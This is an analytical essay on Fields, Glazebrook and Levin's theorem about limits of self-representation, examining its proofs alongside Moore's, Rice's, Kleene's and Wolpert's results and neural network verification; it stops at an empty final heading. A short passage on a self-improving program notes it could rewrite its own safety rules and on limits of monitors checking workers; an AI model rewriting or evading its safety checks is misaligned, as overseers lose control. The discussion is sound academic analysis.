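# Fields, Glazebrook and Levin on the limits of self-representation in physical systems

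## What does the paper claim, and what does it mean by a system that represents itself?

A self-model is a description that a system holds of its own states or processes, such as a person's beliefs about their own motives or a robot's stored map of its joints. In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (*Entropy*, 2024), Fields, Glazebrook and Levin ask how complete such a description can be and whether the system can test it. Their answer is a theorem with three corollaries about what a finite physical system can learn about itself by observation. They conclude that every self-model is a heuristic that may be useful to the system but that the system cannot fully check, even if it adds a component to monitor the rest.

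Chris Fields, of the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University, has long studied how physics should treat observers as parts of the world they observe. James Glazebrook works in the department of mathematics and computer science at Eastern Illinois University. Michael Levin, also at the Allen Discovery Center, studies how cells use electrical signals to build and repair bodies. Fields and Glazebrook did the formal analysis, and all three drafted the text.

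Fields, Glazebrook and Levin claim that a system cannot build or test a model of itself from its own observations alone. They do not deny that people, cells and machines have self-models and use them. They rank the result with the undecidability of the halting problem (no program can work out, for every program and input, whether the run will ever end), and they hold that challenging it requires rejecting axioms of current physics. The claim depends heavily on its definitions.

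### Representation as recorded data

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin use "representation" to mean "a description encoded as classical data". Classical data have definite values that someone or something can write down, copy and compare. Examples are ink on paper, voltages in a chip and the connection weights of a neural network. The state of a quantum object is different because no finite string of bits can fully describe it.

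Philosophers disagree about what makes one thing represent another. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin avoid this dispute by using a definition that requires no mind, language or purpose. Inside a cell, for example, signalling molecules carry a coarse record of the cell's condition to the network that switches genes on and off. That record counts as a representation, as do the activation of a unit in an artificial neural network and the story a person tells about themselves. They can therefore ask the same question about all these systems: to what extent can a system S observe, represent and control its own internal processes? They also ask it about parts of a system, where one component, a metaprocessor, monitors or controls another.

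The requirement for representing something is therefore weak, which makes a limit on self-representation harder to escape. But running a process is not enough to meet it, because a network can compute a function without holding a description of it.

### The whole, its two parts and the boundary

The physical model starts from a finite, isolated whole, U, which a theorist divides in two: the system S and everything else, the environment E. Each part is a collection of degrees of freedom, meaning quantities that can take different values, and a state assigns a value to each. Quantum theory represents the energy of the whole by an operator, the Hamiltonian, which the division splits into three terms:

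$$H_U = H_S + H_E + H_{SE}$$

The first two terms describe what happens inside S and inside E. The third describes the interaction between them, which Fields, Glazebrook and Levin assume is weak, so that most of S and most of E take no direct part in it.

They also require S and E to be separable, meaning that their joint state factors into a state of S and a state of E, $|SE\rangle = |S\rangle|E\rangle$. Otherwise S and E are entangled, and measurements on one are not independent of measurements on the other. Entanglement entropy measures the departure from separability. It is zero when the state factors. For a pair of two-valued particles, its maximum is one bit, which the pair has in an equal superposition of "both up" and "both down".

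Fields, Glazebrook and Marcianò (2022) point out in *The physical meaning of the holographic principle* that weak interaction alone does not guarantee separability. Separability also depends on the description, since the same whole can factor under one choice of variables and not under another. It is also temporary. Fields, Friston and colleagues (2021) note in *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems* that an isolated whole tends towards maximal entanglement in the long run, so the model holds only over comparatively short periods. "All physical systems" thus means all systems that somebody can describe as distinct from their surroundings, for as long as the description holds. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin see no real restriction in this, since without separability there would be no S to ask about.

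Given separability, they write the interaction as

$$H_{SE} = N \beta^k k_B T^k \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i^k M_i^k$$

The index k stands for S or E, because each side has its own version of the sum. Each of the N operators $M_i^k$ is in effect a yes/no question with answer +1 or −1. The weights $\alpha_i^k$ lie between 0 and 1, add up to 1, and set how much each question contributes to the energy. $T^k$ is temperature, and Boltzmann's constant $k_B$ converts it into energy. The factor $\beta^k$ measures how inefficiently side k uses energy. It is at least ln 2, about 0.69, because by Landauer's principle, recording one bit irreversibly takes at least $\ln 2 \, k_B T$ of energy, or roughly $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at body temperature. In the 2021 paper, Fields and colleagues describe the equation as "(Thermodynamics) · (Yes/No questions)".

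That earlier version lacks the N at the front, as does the one in *What an Observer Reads off a Holographic Screen* (Oggad, Glazebrook and Fields, 2026). The difference affects only the energy scale. With the N and equal weights, each question contributes $\beta^k k_B T^k$, whereas without the N, all N questions together contribute that amount. The argument about self-representation uses only the number of bits, which is the same either way.

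Each question concerns a single two-valued element, or qubit, so one can picture the boundary between S and E as an array of N qubits. E sets the qubits and S reads them, then S sets them and E reads them, and the cycle repeats. Oggad and colleagues compare the array to a night sky whose stars flash plus or minus one, some brighter than others and none with a position. The boundary is a mathematical division that need not coincide with a skin or a cell membrane, and its qubits belong to neither S nor E.

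At most N bits of classical information cross the boundary per cycle. In the 2022 paper, Fields and colleagues derive this limit from separability and treat it as a general form of the holographic principle, the physicist Gerard 't Hooft's conjecture that the degrees of freedom on a closed surface can represent everything that happens inside it. The system behind the boundary can vary greatly without changing the interaction. If N is 3, S receives one of eight patterns per cycle, whether E has a hundred degrees of freedom or a hundred billion.

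The same limit applies to memory. In this framework, classical information exists only on boundaries, so S must write any lasting record of its observations onto some of the same N qubits, where E can act on it. The energy for writing must also cross the boundary.

This applies to self-models because a self-model is by definition classical data and so has to sit on a boundary, though not necessarily the outer one. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* (Fields, Albarracin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the quantum framework places a boundary between any two parts of a system that are not entangled. A self-model is then a model that one part of S has of another part. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) accept outright that "self" models are "other" models in their account.

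### Reference frames and their size

A string of plus and minus ones means nothing without a standard of comparison, which physicists call a reference frame. The number three, for example, specifies a length only for someone who has a standard such as a metre stick and an internal means of comparing lengths. Any actual stick or clock is a physical object and so falls under quantum theory, which is why physicists call it a quantum reference frame, or QRF.

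Fields, Glazebrook and Levin extend the term "reference frame" to also cover a process inside the system S. This process, Q, reads some of the boundary qubits, turns the bits into a meaningful outcome, and sets those qubits for the next cycle. For someone reading a thermometer, Q would include whatever in the eye and brain distinguishes the thermometer from the rest of the room and reads its scale.

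Q acts on a part of the boundary called its sector. A sector of m qubits gives Q m bits of input and has dimension $2^m$, since m two-valued elements have $2^m$ joint settings. Q itself has dimension $2^M$, where M is the number of two-valued degrees of freedom needed to build it. Theorem 1, the central result, depends on the difference between m and M. An earlier paper on the same formalism, *Sequential measurements, TQFTs, and TQNNs* (2022), instead uses the "dimension" of a reference frame to mean m.

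Fields, Glazebrook and Levin argue that M is much larger than m because a device that combines its inputs needs parts to do the combining as well as parts for the inputs. Their example is a weighted binary decision tree, which sorts its input through a series of two-way choices. They say specifying one takes on the order of $m^2 \log_2 m$ bits. If that figure were exact, a tree that reads 16 bits would need 1,024 two-valued parts. Its sector has 65,536 possible settings, while the tree itself would have $2^{1024}$, a 309-digit number.

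They do not derive the inequality for the general case. They write that it clearly holds once m is appreciably greater than one, and in the proof they limit it to any Q "of interest". Some such limit is necessary, because a process that only copies its m bits needs few parts beyond those m.

S and E may also divide the boundary into sectors differently. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin call this "free choice", meaning only that the data on the boundary do not determine the division, not that S or E deliberates. E therefore cannot tell from the qubits which ones S reads together or how S interprets them.

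### The free energy principle and the Markov blanket

Much of the paper's vocabulary comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. His free energy principle holds that systems which persist behave as if they were reducing errors in their predictions about the inputs they receive. In the 2025 paper, Fields and colleagues describe the principle as a dictionary that translates the language of physics into that of inference. They add that an outside observer can never directly verify the translation, because the system's boundary hides its internal states.

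In this literature the boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of states through which all influence between inside and outside must pass. Once the state of the blanket is known, the outside gives no further information about the inside. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin treat their array of N qubits as the quantum counterpart of a Markov blanket.

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin need the blanket throughout their proofs, but they use the tendency to reduce prediction error only in the third corollary, on the incompleteness of models. Theorem 1 does not require S to minimise anything. This matters because the free energy principle has critics. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* analyses the classical version and finds that only very specialised systems satisfy both the blanket condition and a further condition on how their parts influence one another. Living things generally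 do not resemble those systems, because their exchanges between inside and outside are asymmetric. The objection does not carry over directly to the 2024 theorem, which assumes separability in place of the classical conditions, but it does count against the way Fields and his co-authors treat every distinguishable object as having a blanket.

### Where the result comes from

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin trace their work back to the law of requisite variety, which the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The law says that a regulator can hold an outcome steady only if it has enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Suppose there are six possible disturbances, and under any one response they lead to six different outcomes. A regulator with three responses can then, at best, narrow the six outcomes to two. Theorem 1 is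 the same type of argument, but it compares bits of access with degrees of freedom. Ashby also wrote about the black box, a device that can be studied only through its inputs and outputs. One starting point of Fields's *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) is Ashby's remark that black-box theory is really the theory of all objects, once one asks what information an observer gets from them and how. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin also name two theorems from the 1950s as forerunners, Edward Moore's on black boxes and Henry Rice's on programs.

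Svozil (2016) reached a similar conclusion by a separate route. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* argues that quantum systems can inspect themselves only within limits, based on the paradoxes of self-reference and the exchange of discrete quanta in measurement.

The closest precedent is an earlier paper by Fields and Glazebrook, *Separability, Contextuality, and the Quantum Frame Problem* (2023). The original frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed for artificial intelligence in 1969, is the problem of specifying efficiently what does not change when an agent acts. A robot that moves a box, for example, needs to know which of its other beliefs about the room still hold. In the quantum version, the agent must determine whether a given action changes the entanglement entropy of the environment. Fields and Glazebrook argue that no finite agent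 can decide this. The entropy in question is a maximum over all the ways of dividing the environment in two, and a single reference frame cannot measure it. Adding frames does not help, because compatible frames amount to a single frame and incompatible ones belong to separate components of the agent, each with the same limitation.

Fields and Glazebrook call the problem algorithmically undecidable, but their proof shows that the agent lacks the data, which is different from having all the data and no algorithm. They also have to explain why physicists do detect entanglement in the laboratory. They reply that two experimenters who pool their results must assume beforehand that they share a reference frame, rather than infer this from the results.

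On their account, therefore, no agent can establish that all the effects of its actions fall within one known part of its surroundings. The 2024 theorem extends this kind of limit to cases where what is being studied is another component of the same system, or the reference frame doing the observing.

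## How does the proof run, and does each step hold?

Theorem 1 concerns a finite system S and Q, one of the reference frames with which S reads its boundary. It has four clauses:

1. By using Q, S cannot find out how large Q is, how large Q's sector is, or Q's complete input-output function, meaning the full rule for what Q does with every possible input.
2. By using Q, S cannot find out any of these things about another of its own frames.
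3. By using Q, S cannot find out the size or the input-output function of a frame in any other system, up to and including the whole environment E.
4. If S has two parts, neither part can find out the size or the input-output function of the other's frames.

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin take this to mean that no physical system can determine its own observational capabilities or those of any other system. Since a frame also gives data their meaning, they present the theorem as extending an argument by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who held that observers cannot deduce each other's semantics. They add that observers cannot deduce their own. The proof of each clause is only a few sentences long, so whether it holds depends heavily on what it assumes.

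### Counting the parts of a frame

The proof of clause 1 starts from the premise that M, the number of two-valued parts needed to build Q, is larger than m, the number of bits Q reads. The argument is that Q therefore does not have access to enough bits to count its own parts, so S cannot find out Q's size. The other two limits follow from this one. To specify the size of the sector, S would have to specify Q's architecture, which includes Q's size, and to specify the input-output function, S would have to specify the size of the sector.

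But writing down how many parts a thing has takes far fewer bits than the thing has parts. The decision tree that reads 16 bits has 1,024 parts, and the number 1,024 has only 11 binary digits, so it fits into the tree's sector with five bits to spare. Under the same formula, m² log₂ m, the number fits for every m from 8 upwards, and the margin widens as frames get larger. (The dimension $2^{1024}$, written out in full, has 1,025 binary digits, but anyone who has the exponent has the dimension.)

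Counting also does not require seeing all the parts at once. A turnstile with an 11-digit binary counter can count 1,024 people if they go through one at a time. So lack of room does not prove clause 1.

A better defence relies on the word "access". Q's parts are inside S, whereas Q reads the boundary, where E has set the qubits. E could have set the same 16 bits whatever Q consisted of, so reading them does not give Q access to its parts. This is probably the argument that Fields, Glazebrook and Levin need, but it makes the comparison between m and M unnecessary, since it works equally well for a frame with no more parts than inputs. It also leaves a gap, because Q writes to its sector as well as reading it, and E may send back something that depends on what Q wrote, as a mirror does. A long series of such exchanges could carry a good deal of information about Q.

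Storage space does matter for the complete input-output function. A table for a device with 16 bits in and 16 bits out has 65,536 rows of 16 bits each, or 1,048,576 bits. Shorter descriptions may exist (the decision tree needs about 1,024 bits), but 16 bits cannot hold those either. The bit count therefore shows that one sector cannot at any one time hold a full description of the frame that reads it. S might still spread the description over the rest of the boundary, if the boundary is large enough.

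### Reading what another frame reads

Clause 2 depends on the claim that Q cannot access all the bits in the sector of a different frame, Q′. If that is true, Q cannot measure them all, and S cannot use Q to work out what Q′ does or how large it is. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin give no argument for this claim, and the definition of a sector does not seem to guarantee it. For example, if Q reads qubits 1 to 8 and Q′ reads qubits 3 to 5, Q reads everything that Q′ reads.

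Their best reply comes from the earlier paper on the quantum frame problem. Fields and Glazebrook prove there that if two components of a system are separable, their frames do not commute, so S cannot use the frames together and no joint probability distribution covers the outcomes of both. Frames that commute count as one, so if Q and Q′ commute, clause 1 applies to them together. If they do not commute, Q may reach the same qubits but cannot read them as Q′ does. This is a good reply, though when the frames commute it makes clause 2 only as strong as clause 1. Also, seeing everything that goes into a device does not show what it would do with other inputs.

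For clause 3, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin argue that S "can determine nothing" about the other system's frames, because at least part of that system's internal state lies beyond the boundary, where S cannot measure it. "Nothing" is too strong, and they depart from it when they discuss the second corollary, where they allow one component to discover that another is alternating between frames that cannot work together. The step supports only the weaker conclusion that S cannot determine the other system's frames completely.

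Clause 4 follows from the same argument. Two parts of S have no degrees of freedom in common, so each belongs to the other's environment, and the boundary between them limits information just as the outer boundary does. Of all the clauses, this one matters most for self-representation, because it implies that belonging to the same body or machine gives a component no advantage in studying its neighbour.

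### Moore's theorem on black boxes

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin say that, for classical systems, all of Theorem 1 follows from a theorem that Edward Moore published in 1956. Moore studied machines with a finite number of internal states. At each step the machine receives an input symbol, moves to a new state and produces an output symbol. The experimenter chooses the inputs and records the outputs but cannot look inside the machine. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is a different machine that would have given the same results, although some other experiment would distinguish the two.

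Suppose one machine always outputs 0, and another outputs 0 for 1,000 steps and then outputs 1. No test of 1,000 steps can tell them apart, and for any longer test, one can build a machine that switches to 1 only after the test ends.

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin point out that the environment of any system behind a boundary is a black box to that system. They read clauses 3 and 4 as Moore's theorem in its original setting, and clauses 1 and 2 as the same theorem applied to an observer who experiments on herself. Moore's theorem is a much firmer basis for the clauses than the count of bits, because it does not depend on how m compares with M and it holds even if the experimenter can keep unlimited notes. It also covers the mirror case, since a long series of exchanges is still a finite experiment.

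But Moore also proved positive results for machines with a known limit on their number of states. An experimenter who has the full description of an n-state machine needs at most n − 1 steps to tell apart any two states that behave differently. If she knows only that the machine has at most n states and can get from any state to any other, one sufficiently long experiment identifies it, apart from differences that never affect its outputs.

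The example shows why a limit on the number of states helps so much. To wait 1,000 steps, the second machine has to count them, so it needs at least 1,001 states. Suppose instead that a machine ignores its inputs and the experimenter knows it has at most 1,000 states. After 1,000 zeros, it has either gone through all its states or returned to an earlier one. In both cases only zeros can follow, so the test is conclusive.

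So a system that knew a limit on the size of one of its components, and had enough time and memory, could in principle work out what that component does. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin can reply that S cannot learn the limit by observation, because the data on the boundary are compatible with an interior of almost any size. They assume that S is finite, but that doesn't give S a specific limit. S would have to get a correct one from elsewhere, such as from a designer, and observation might then be enough.

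The tests can also take far too long to run. In the 2021 paper on the free energy principle, Fields and colleagues estimate that recording one bit at body temperature takes at least roughly 30 femtoseconds ($3 \times 10^{-14}$ seconds). At one trial per 30 femtoseconds, trying every setting of a 100-bit sector once would take more than a billion years. This is a serious practical obstacle, but not the kind of limit the theorem is supposed to establish.

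### From not knowing to not controlling

The first two corollaries are about a system with two parts, which can be thought of as a monitor and a worker. According to Corollary 1, the monitor cannot act specifically to replace one of the worker's frames with another that the monitor has chosen. The one-sentence proof is that, by Theorem 1, the monitor cannot determine that the worker has either frame, so it cannot act specifically to turn one into the other. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin conclude that components can act on each other but "cannot deterministically control each other's behavior".

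That conclusion does not follow. A thermostat can switch a boiler from idling to heating every time without any information about how the boiler works. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin themselves describe a neural network in which a one-bit switch activates one of two frames.

Their best defence is the word "specifically". The thermostat works because somebody matched it to the boiler. A component with only its own observations could not establish which action leads to which frame, so it could not aim at a particular frame and confirm that it had got there. They also cite a theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby (1970) that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. This does not show that control requires knowledge, because evolution or an engineer can make a regulator into a good model without the regulator finding anything out. Corollary 1 plausibly limits what a component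 can plan and verify from observation, but it does not limit what a component can reliably do.

Corollary 2 is that the monitor cannot detect the changes of context that make the worker switch from one frame to another. The proof supports only a weaker claim. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin accept that the monitor can find evidence in the worker's statistics that context matters. But the monitor cannot determine what counts as a different context for the worker, or at what level of the worker's processing the difference arises. Similarly, if a clerk sorts the same kind of letter differently on different days, a supervisor who sees only the sorted piles can tell that the clerk has more than one rule, but not what the clerk treats as a different occasion.

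### Completeness, entanglement and Gödel

Corollary 3 is that the models in any physical system are incomplete, because the system can receive inputs that it cannot predict. Adding frames or monitoring layers does not help. A new layer is one more component, and clause 4 applies to it as to all the others. The proof begins from S's inability to determine the frames of its environment. (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin cite clause 2 here, but the environment comes under clause 3. Nothing depends on the slip.)

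The proof then considers what would happen if S did reach perfect prediction, as the free energy principle implies it would in the limit. Fields and colleagues, who gave the full argument in 2021, trace prediction error to insufficient learning and noise. Even if S learned perfectly, noise would remain unless S and E used matching frames on exactly the same sector. E's frame is a quantum process, which no finite string of classical bits fully describes, so only an exact duplicate could predict everything it will do. To make the duplicate, S would have to copy E's internal quantum state, but the no-cloning theorem (no physical process can copy an unknown quantum state) rules this out while S and E are separable. Matching frames therefore require entanglement, and once S and E are entangled, neither has a state of its own. On this argument, a system with a perfect model of its environment would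 no longer be a system. Fields and colleagues compare this to an atom absorbing a photon, after which the photon is no longer a separate thing.

I don't think anyone should read this as covering every environment, though.

If the environment only sends a repeating pattern, S can predict it perfectly with a mechanism quite unlike the one that produces it. Moore's theorem relies on the fact that different machines can produce the same outputs. S needs the duplicate only if E's future behaviour is too rich for anything simpler to match. In a simple environment, S's model could be complete, but S could not establish that it was, since the pattern might change at the next step.

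Fields, Glazebrook and Levin compare Corollary 3 to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931. Gödel showed that if a consistent system of axioms is rich enough for arithmetic, and a mechanical procedure can list its axioms, then some statements can be neither proved nor refuted within it. The corollary has the same form if "received" is read as "true" and "predicted" as "provable". New axioms settle some of the open statements and leave others open, much as new layers leave some inputs unpredicted. They also see two other similarities: both results concern finite constructions (proofs or predictions), and both depend on the contradictions that come with perfect self-reference. Fields and Glazebrook made a similar comparison in 2023, with an action's side effects as the truths and an agent's causal model as the proof.

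The comparison with Gödel is loose. Gödel constructed a particular statement that in effect asserts its own unprovability, and complete knowledge of the axioms does not make it provable from them. The proof of Corollary 3 identifies no particular input, and its limit comes largely from information that S lacks. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) is closer to Gödel's method. It gives a general account of devices that observe, predict or recollect, and does not depend on quantum theory. No such device can correctly answer the yes-or-no question of whether its own answer will be "no". This limit is far narrower than Theorem 1, but better access to the device's interior would not remove it.

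### The assumption of separability

Every step so far requires S and E to be separable, but separability is only ever approximate and temporary. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin can reply that when separability fails badly, no distinct S remains to have better self-knowledge, so the failure does not produce a counterexample.

If S and E are slightly entangled, the limits hold only approximately, and Theorem 1 has no error term to show how good the approximation is. Fields and Glazebrook proved in 2023 that no finite system can measure the entanglement across its own boundary, so only a theorist outside S can judge whether the theorem applies to S.

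The assumption also comes close to containing the conclusion, because if observation means reading a boundary, then almost by definition S does not observe its own interior. A similar issue has come up in relational quantum mechanics, an interpretation in which a system has a quantum state only relative to another system. *Relational Quantum Mechanics and Contextuality* (2023) reports that Carlo Rovelli claimed that certain no-go theorems imply that a system cannot measure itself, but that others have disputed whether those theorems apply to self-measurement. The paper therefore takes it as an axiom that a system cannot measure itself. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin go further, because they allow boundaries inside S and ask what one part can learn about another. But that part of their case depends on Moore's type of argument, and the quantum formalism mainly supplies the boundary.

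### The scope that the authors claim

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin allow that systems can have self-models and that a metaprocessor can use a model of another component to influence what that component does. But they rule out building such models by induction from observational data or testing them against such data.

Both exclusions make sense only for complete models. The model "this machine always outputs 0" is testable in the ordinary sense, since a single 1 refutes it, and a person who believes they never lose their temper can find out they are wrong. But without some prior limit on the possibilities, no finite run of observations can confirm that a self-model is right for every input. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin therefore describe self-models as heuristics that a system can learn only under supervision from its environment and could become complete only if the system ceased to be distinct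 from that environment.

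## Can a system get round the limit by being given its own program, or by being checked from outside?

Theorem 1 restricts what a system can learn about its parts by observing them. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin argue that a system could not get round this limit by being given a part's program, for example if a robot's designer stored the complete program of its vision module in its memory. They cite a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953, which they say implies that S could not in general determine the input-output behaviour of one of its reference frames even if it had the frame's program.

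### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem is about properties of the function that a program computes, such as outputting 0 for every input. Two programs that compute the same function either both have such a property or both lack it, whereas they can differ in whether they are under 100 lines long. Rice proved that if some programs have a given property of the computed function and others lack it, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether it has the property. In symbols, let $\varphi_e$ be the function that program number e computes, which is undefined for inputs on which the program never stops. For any set P of such functions, an algorithm can decide membership of $\{e : \varphi_e \in P\}$ only if P contains all of them or none.

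The theorem therefore shows that no single method works for every program. It does not rule out analysing a particular program. For example, "print 0 and stop" clearly always prints 0.

Rice's theorem also requires programs with unlimited memory. A device with b bits of memory has at most $2^b$ internal states, so once it has its input and runs on its own, it must stop or begin to repeat itself within $2^b$ steps. One can therefore always find out whether a run will end, and tabulate the device's whole input-output function by trying each input in turn. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin assume that S is finite, so Rice's theorem does not apply to its frames.

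The real obstacle is the size of the table, which doubles with every extra input bit. The number of functions that the device might be computing grows much faster still:

| Input bits | Rows in the table | Possible functions with a one-bit output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | a 309-digit number |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | a 315,653-digit number |

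A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so a table with one row for each possible image would have about $10^{236}$ rows. The observable universe has only around $10^{80}$ atoms. Even with a component's program, S may well be unable to work out everything the component does. But this is due to a shortage of time and space, and whether there is a shortage depends on the program, since a short argument can sometimes replace an enormous table.

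### Programs that contain their own description

A complete self-description can seem impossible, because it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. But programmers have long known how to write a quine, a program that prints its own text. This one, in the language Python, is 41 characters long:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The part between quotation marks is a template. The final command prints the template after replacing `%r` with a quoted copy of the template and `%%` with a single percent sign. The program avoids an endless regress by using the same string both as the template and as the text to insert.

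The quine is also relevant to the bit-counting argument for clause 1. Its 21-character template is enough to regenerate all 41 characters of the quine. A part can carry a full description of the whole if the whole is repetitive enough and something else, here the Python interpreter, carries out the instructions.

John von Neumann had used the same idea in the late 1940s to design an automaton that builds a copy of itself from loose parts. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes its three components: a constructor that builds whatever machine a blueprint specifies, a copier that duplicates blueprints without interpreting them, and a controller that directs both. The blueprint describes these components but not itself. The copier duplicates the blueprint, the constructor builds a new machine from it, and the controller attaches the duplicate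 to the new machine. Unlike the quine, the automaton includes its own interpreter, but it still depends on a supply of parts.

Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem (1938) covers both cases. Let f be any computable procedure that turns every program into some program. Then there is a program e that computes the same function as f(e):

$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}$$

If f turns each text x into the program "print x", then e does the same as "print e", so e is a quine. To prove that such an e exists, let s(x) be the program that runs x on x's own text and then runs the program that x outputs. Let m be a program that computes f(s(x)) from x, and let e be s(m). When e runs, it first runs m on m's own text, which yields f(s(m)), or f(e), and then runs f(e). A programmer can therefore write any program as if its own text were available to it.

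Kleene's theorem also gives a quick proof of Rice's. If an algorithm D could tell whether any given program always outputs 0, we could write a program that obtains its own text, runs D on it, and outputs 1 if D answers "always 0" and 0 otherwise. D's answer would be wrong in both cases. The program can defeat a general method for predicting it because it has access to its own complete description.

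### A program that simulates itself

Zhang and colleagues apply Kleene's theorem to a procedure $f_T$ that simulates a program for up to T steps. This produces a program that simulates its own text for up to T steps, which the mathematician Nigel Cutland called "introspection". Zhang and colleagues say that the bound T is necessary because Kleene's theorem requires a procedure that is defined for every program. But if $f_T$ only has to write the simulating program, it meets that requirement without a bound. The bound ensures that the simulation ends. Without it, the program could keep simulating itself simulating itself and never produce a result.

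A program that simulates itself cannot use the simulation to predict all its behaviour. Simulating 1,000 steps normally takes more than 1,000 steps, so by the time the simulation finishes, the program has already run past the steps it simulated.

Zhang and colleagues then add a part that scores the simulated behaviour and a part that uses the score to rewrite the program. They name two things this self-improving program cannot certify. First, by Rice's theorem, no general algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary rewrite is an improvement. They avoid this problem by scoring only the first T steps, so a rewrite that causes its first error at step T + 1 can pass. Second, by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. The program therefore cannot fully certify a successor that relies on the same reasoning, and they ask only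 for approximate trust over the same T steps.

They also conclude that the program's text alone cannot keep a safety rule secure, since the program can rewrite any part of that text. Somebody has to enforce such rules from a place the program cannot write to.

### What self-description does to the claim about heuristics

None of this contradicts Theorem 1. A quine's self-description is correct because the programmer made it so, not because the program observed itself. If someone adds the command `x = 1` to the end of the 41-character program, it will still print the old 41 characters. The description will then be wrong, and the program has no way to detect the error. Moore's theorem would still apply to an observer who could see only the program's behaviour.

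Self-describing programs challenge Fields, Glazebrook and Levin's broader conclusion that self-models "can only be heuristic". If "heuristic" means incomplete or approximate, a quine is a counterexample, since it has an exact and complete model of its own program. If it means that the system cannot confirm the model by its own observations, a quine does not refute the conclusion. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin could add that a designer who installs a self-model provides a form of the environmental supervision they allow. They could also say that a program's text lacks the sort of completeness that Corollary 3 denies, because it does not predict the inputs the environment will send. Both replies are fair, but they defend a much narrower claim than that all self-knowledge is approximate.

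### A limit that survives access to the program

Wolpert's result on inference devices concerns a kind of self-prediction that no amount of supplied information makes possible. Wolpert starts with U, the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. A device consists of two functions on U. The setup X(u) is how the device is configured in history u, and the conclusion Y(u) is its answer, +1 for yes or −1 for no. Let Γ(u) be some quantity of interest, such as tomorrow's temperature. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x that guarantees a correct answer to the question "is Γ equal to γ?":

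$$X(u) = x \;\Rightarrow\; \big(Y(u) = +1 \text{ exactly when } \Gamma(u) = \gamma\big)$$

This must hold for every history u in which the device has that setup. No device can answer whether its own conclusion Y is −1, the case where Γ is Y and γ is −1, because Y would have to be +1 exactly when Y is −1.

Wolpert shows that the same problem affects predictions about the outside world. Suppose the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, and a computer displays its answer at noon. Let H be the set of states that the universe could be in at one o'clock if the display reads "yes" at noon. We ask the computer whether the universe will be outside H at one o'clock. If the display reads "yes", the universe will be inside H, and if it reads "no", the universe will be outside, so the answer is wrong either way, even if the programmer has written the correct answer into the program.

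Wolpert assumes much less than the 2024 paper. The argument requires only that the device is part of the universe it answers questions about. It does not assume separability, a boundary or a limit on the number of bits, and it holds even for a computer of unlimited power. But Wolpert also proves that for any quantity with at least two possible values, some device infers it. The framework therefore does not rule out a machine that correctly reports how many parts it has, which clause 1 says no system can find out by observation.

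Wolpert also proves that two devices cannot both infer each other's conclusions if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Suppose a monitor and a worker could. The monitor would have a setup that makes its conclusion always equal to the worker's, and the worker would have a setup that makes its conclusion always the opposite of the monitor's. If both were in those setups, their conclusions would have to be both equal and opposite. But Wolpert's framework still allows the monitor to infer the worker's conclusions if the worker cannot infer the monitor's. It therefore allows an outside checker, which clauses 3 and 4 of Theorem 1 appear to rule out.

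### Proofs about a network's behaviour

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin say that Theorem 1 means the environment can determine how large a system's goals can be better than the system can. This is hard to reconcile with clause 3, which restricts what any outside observer, including the environment, can determine.

Artificial neural networks are a difficult case for the clause because engineers do not have to treat them as black boxes. They can copy and count the weights and record the activation of every unit for any input. The framework seems to permit this, since weights are classical data, and the framework places classical data on boundaries, where other systems can read them. The engineers do have to assume that the machine is running the weights they copied.

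Software that has access to a network's weights can prove things about the network that no finite number of test inputs could establish. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* on a contest in which 13 such tools attempted tasks from a set of 3,618, involving 553 networks. Each task specifies a network, a range of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. For example, the range might be every image that differs only slightly from a certain photograph, and the condition might be that the network classifies them all alike. A tool scores 10 points for proving that the condition holds or for finding an input that violates it. It scores nothing if it runs out of time, and it loses 150 points for a wrong result.

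Many of the tools work by calculating bounds. Suppose a small network outputs max(0, x) + max(0, −x), where x can be any number from −1 to 1. Each term is at most 1, so the output is at most 2. If the tool splits the range at zero, one of the terms is always 0 in each half, and the bound improves to 1, so two short calculations cover infinitely many inputs. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines more refined bounds with this kind of splitting. Researchers at Stony Brook University created the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent.

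These proofs show that an outside observer with the weights can determine a good deal about what a network does. But each proof covers only one condition over one range of inputs, which is far less than the network's complete input-output function. The largest network in the contest had 138 million parameters, while the largest language models have trillions. Precise conditions are also much harder to write for a language model, because "the answer is honest" does not translate into limits on a few output numbers.

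Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic in their proofs, but computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues note that an input very close to the limit may therefore violate the condition on one software setup and satisfy it on another. The organisers fixed the software versions to make the results reproducible. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

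A system could run one of these tools on a copy of its own weights to get proofs about its own behaviour. But like the quine, it would depend on someone giving it an accurate copy.

### Complete accounts of a model's mechanisms

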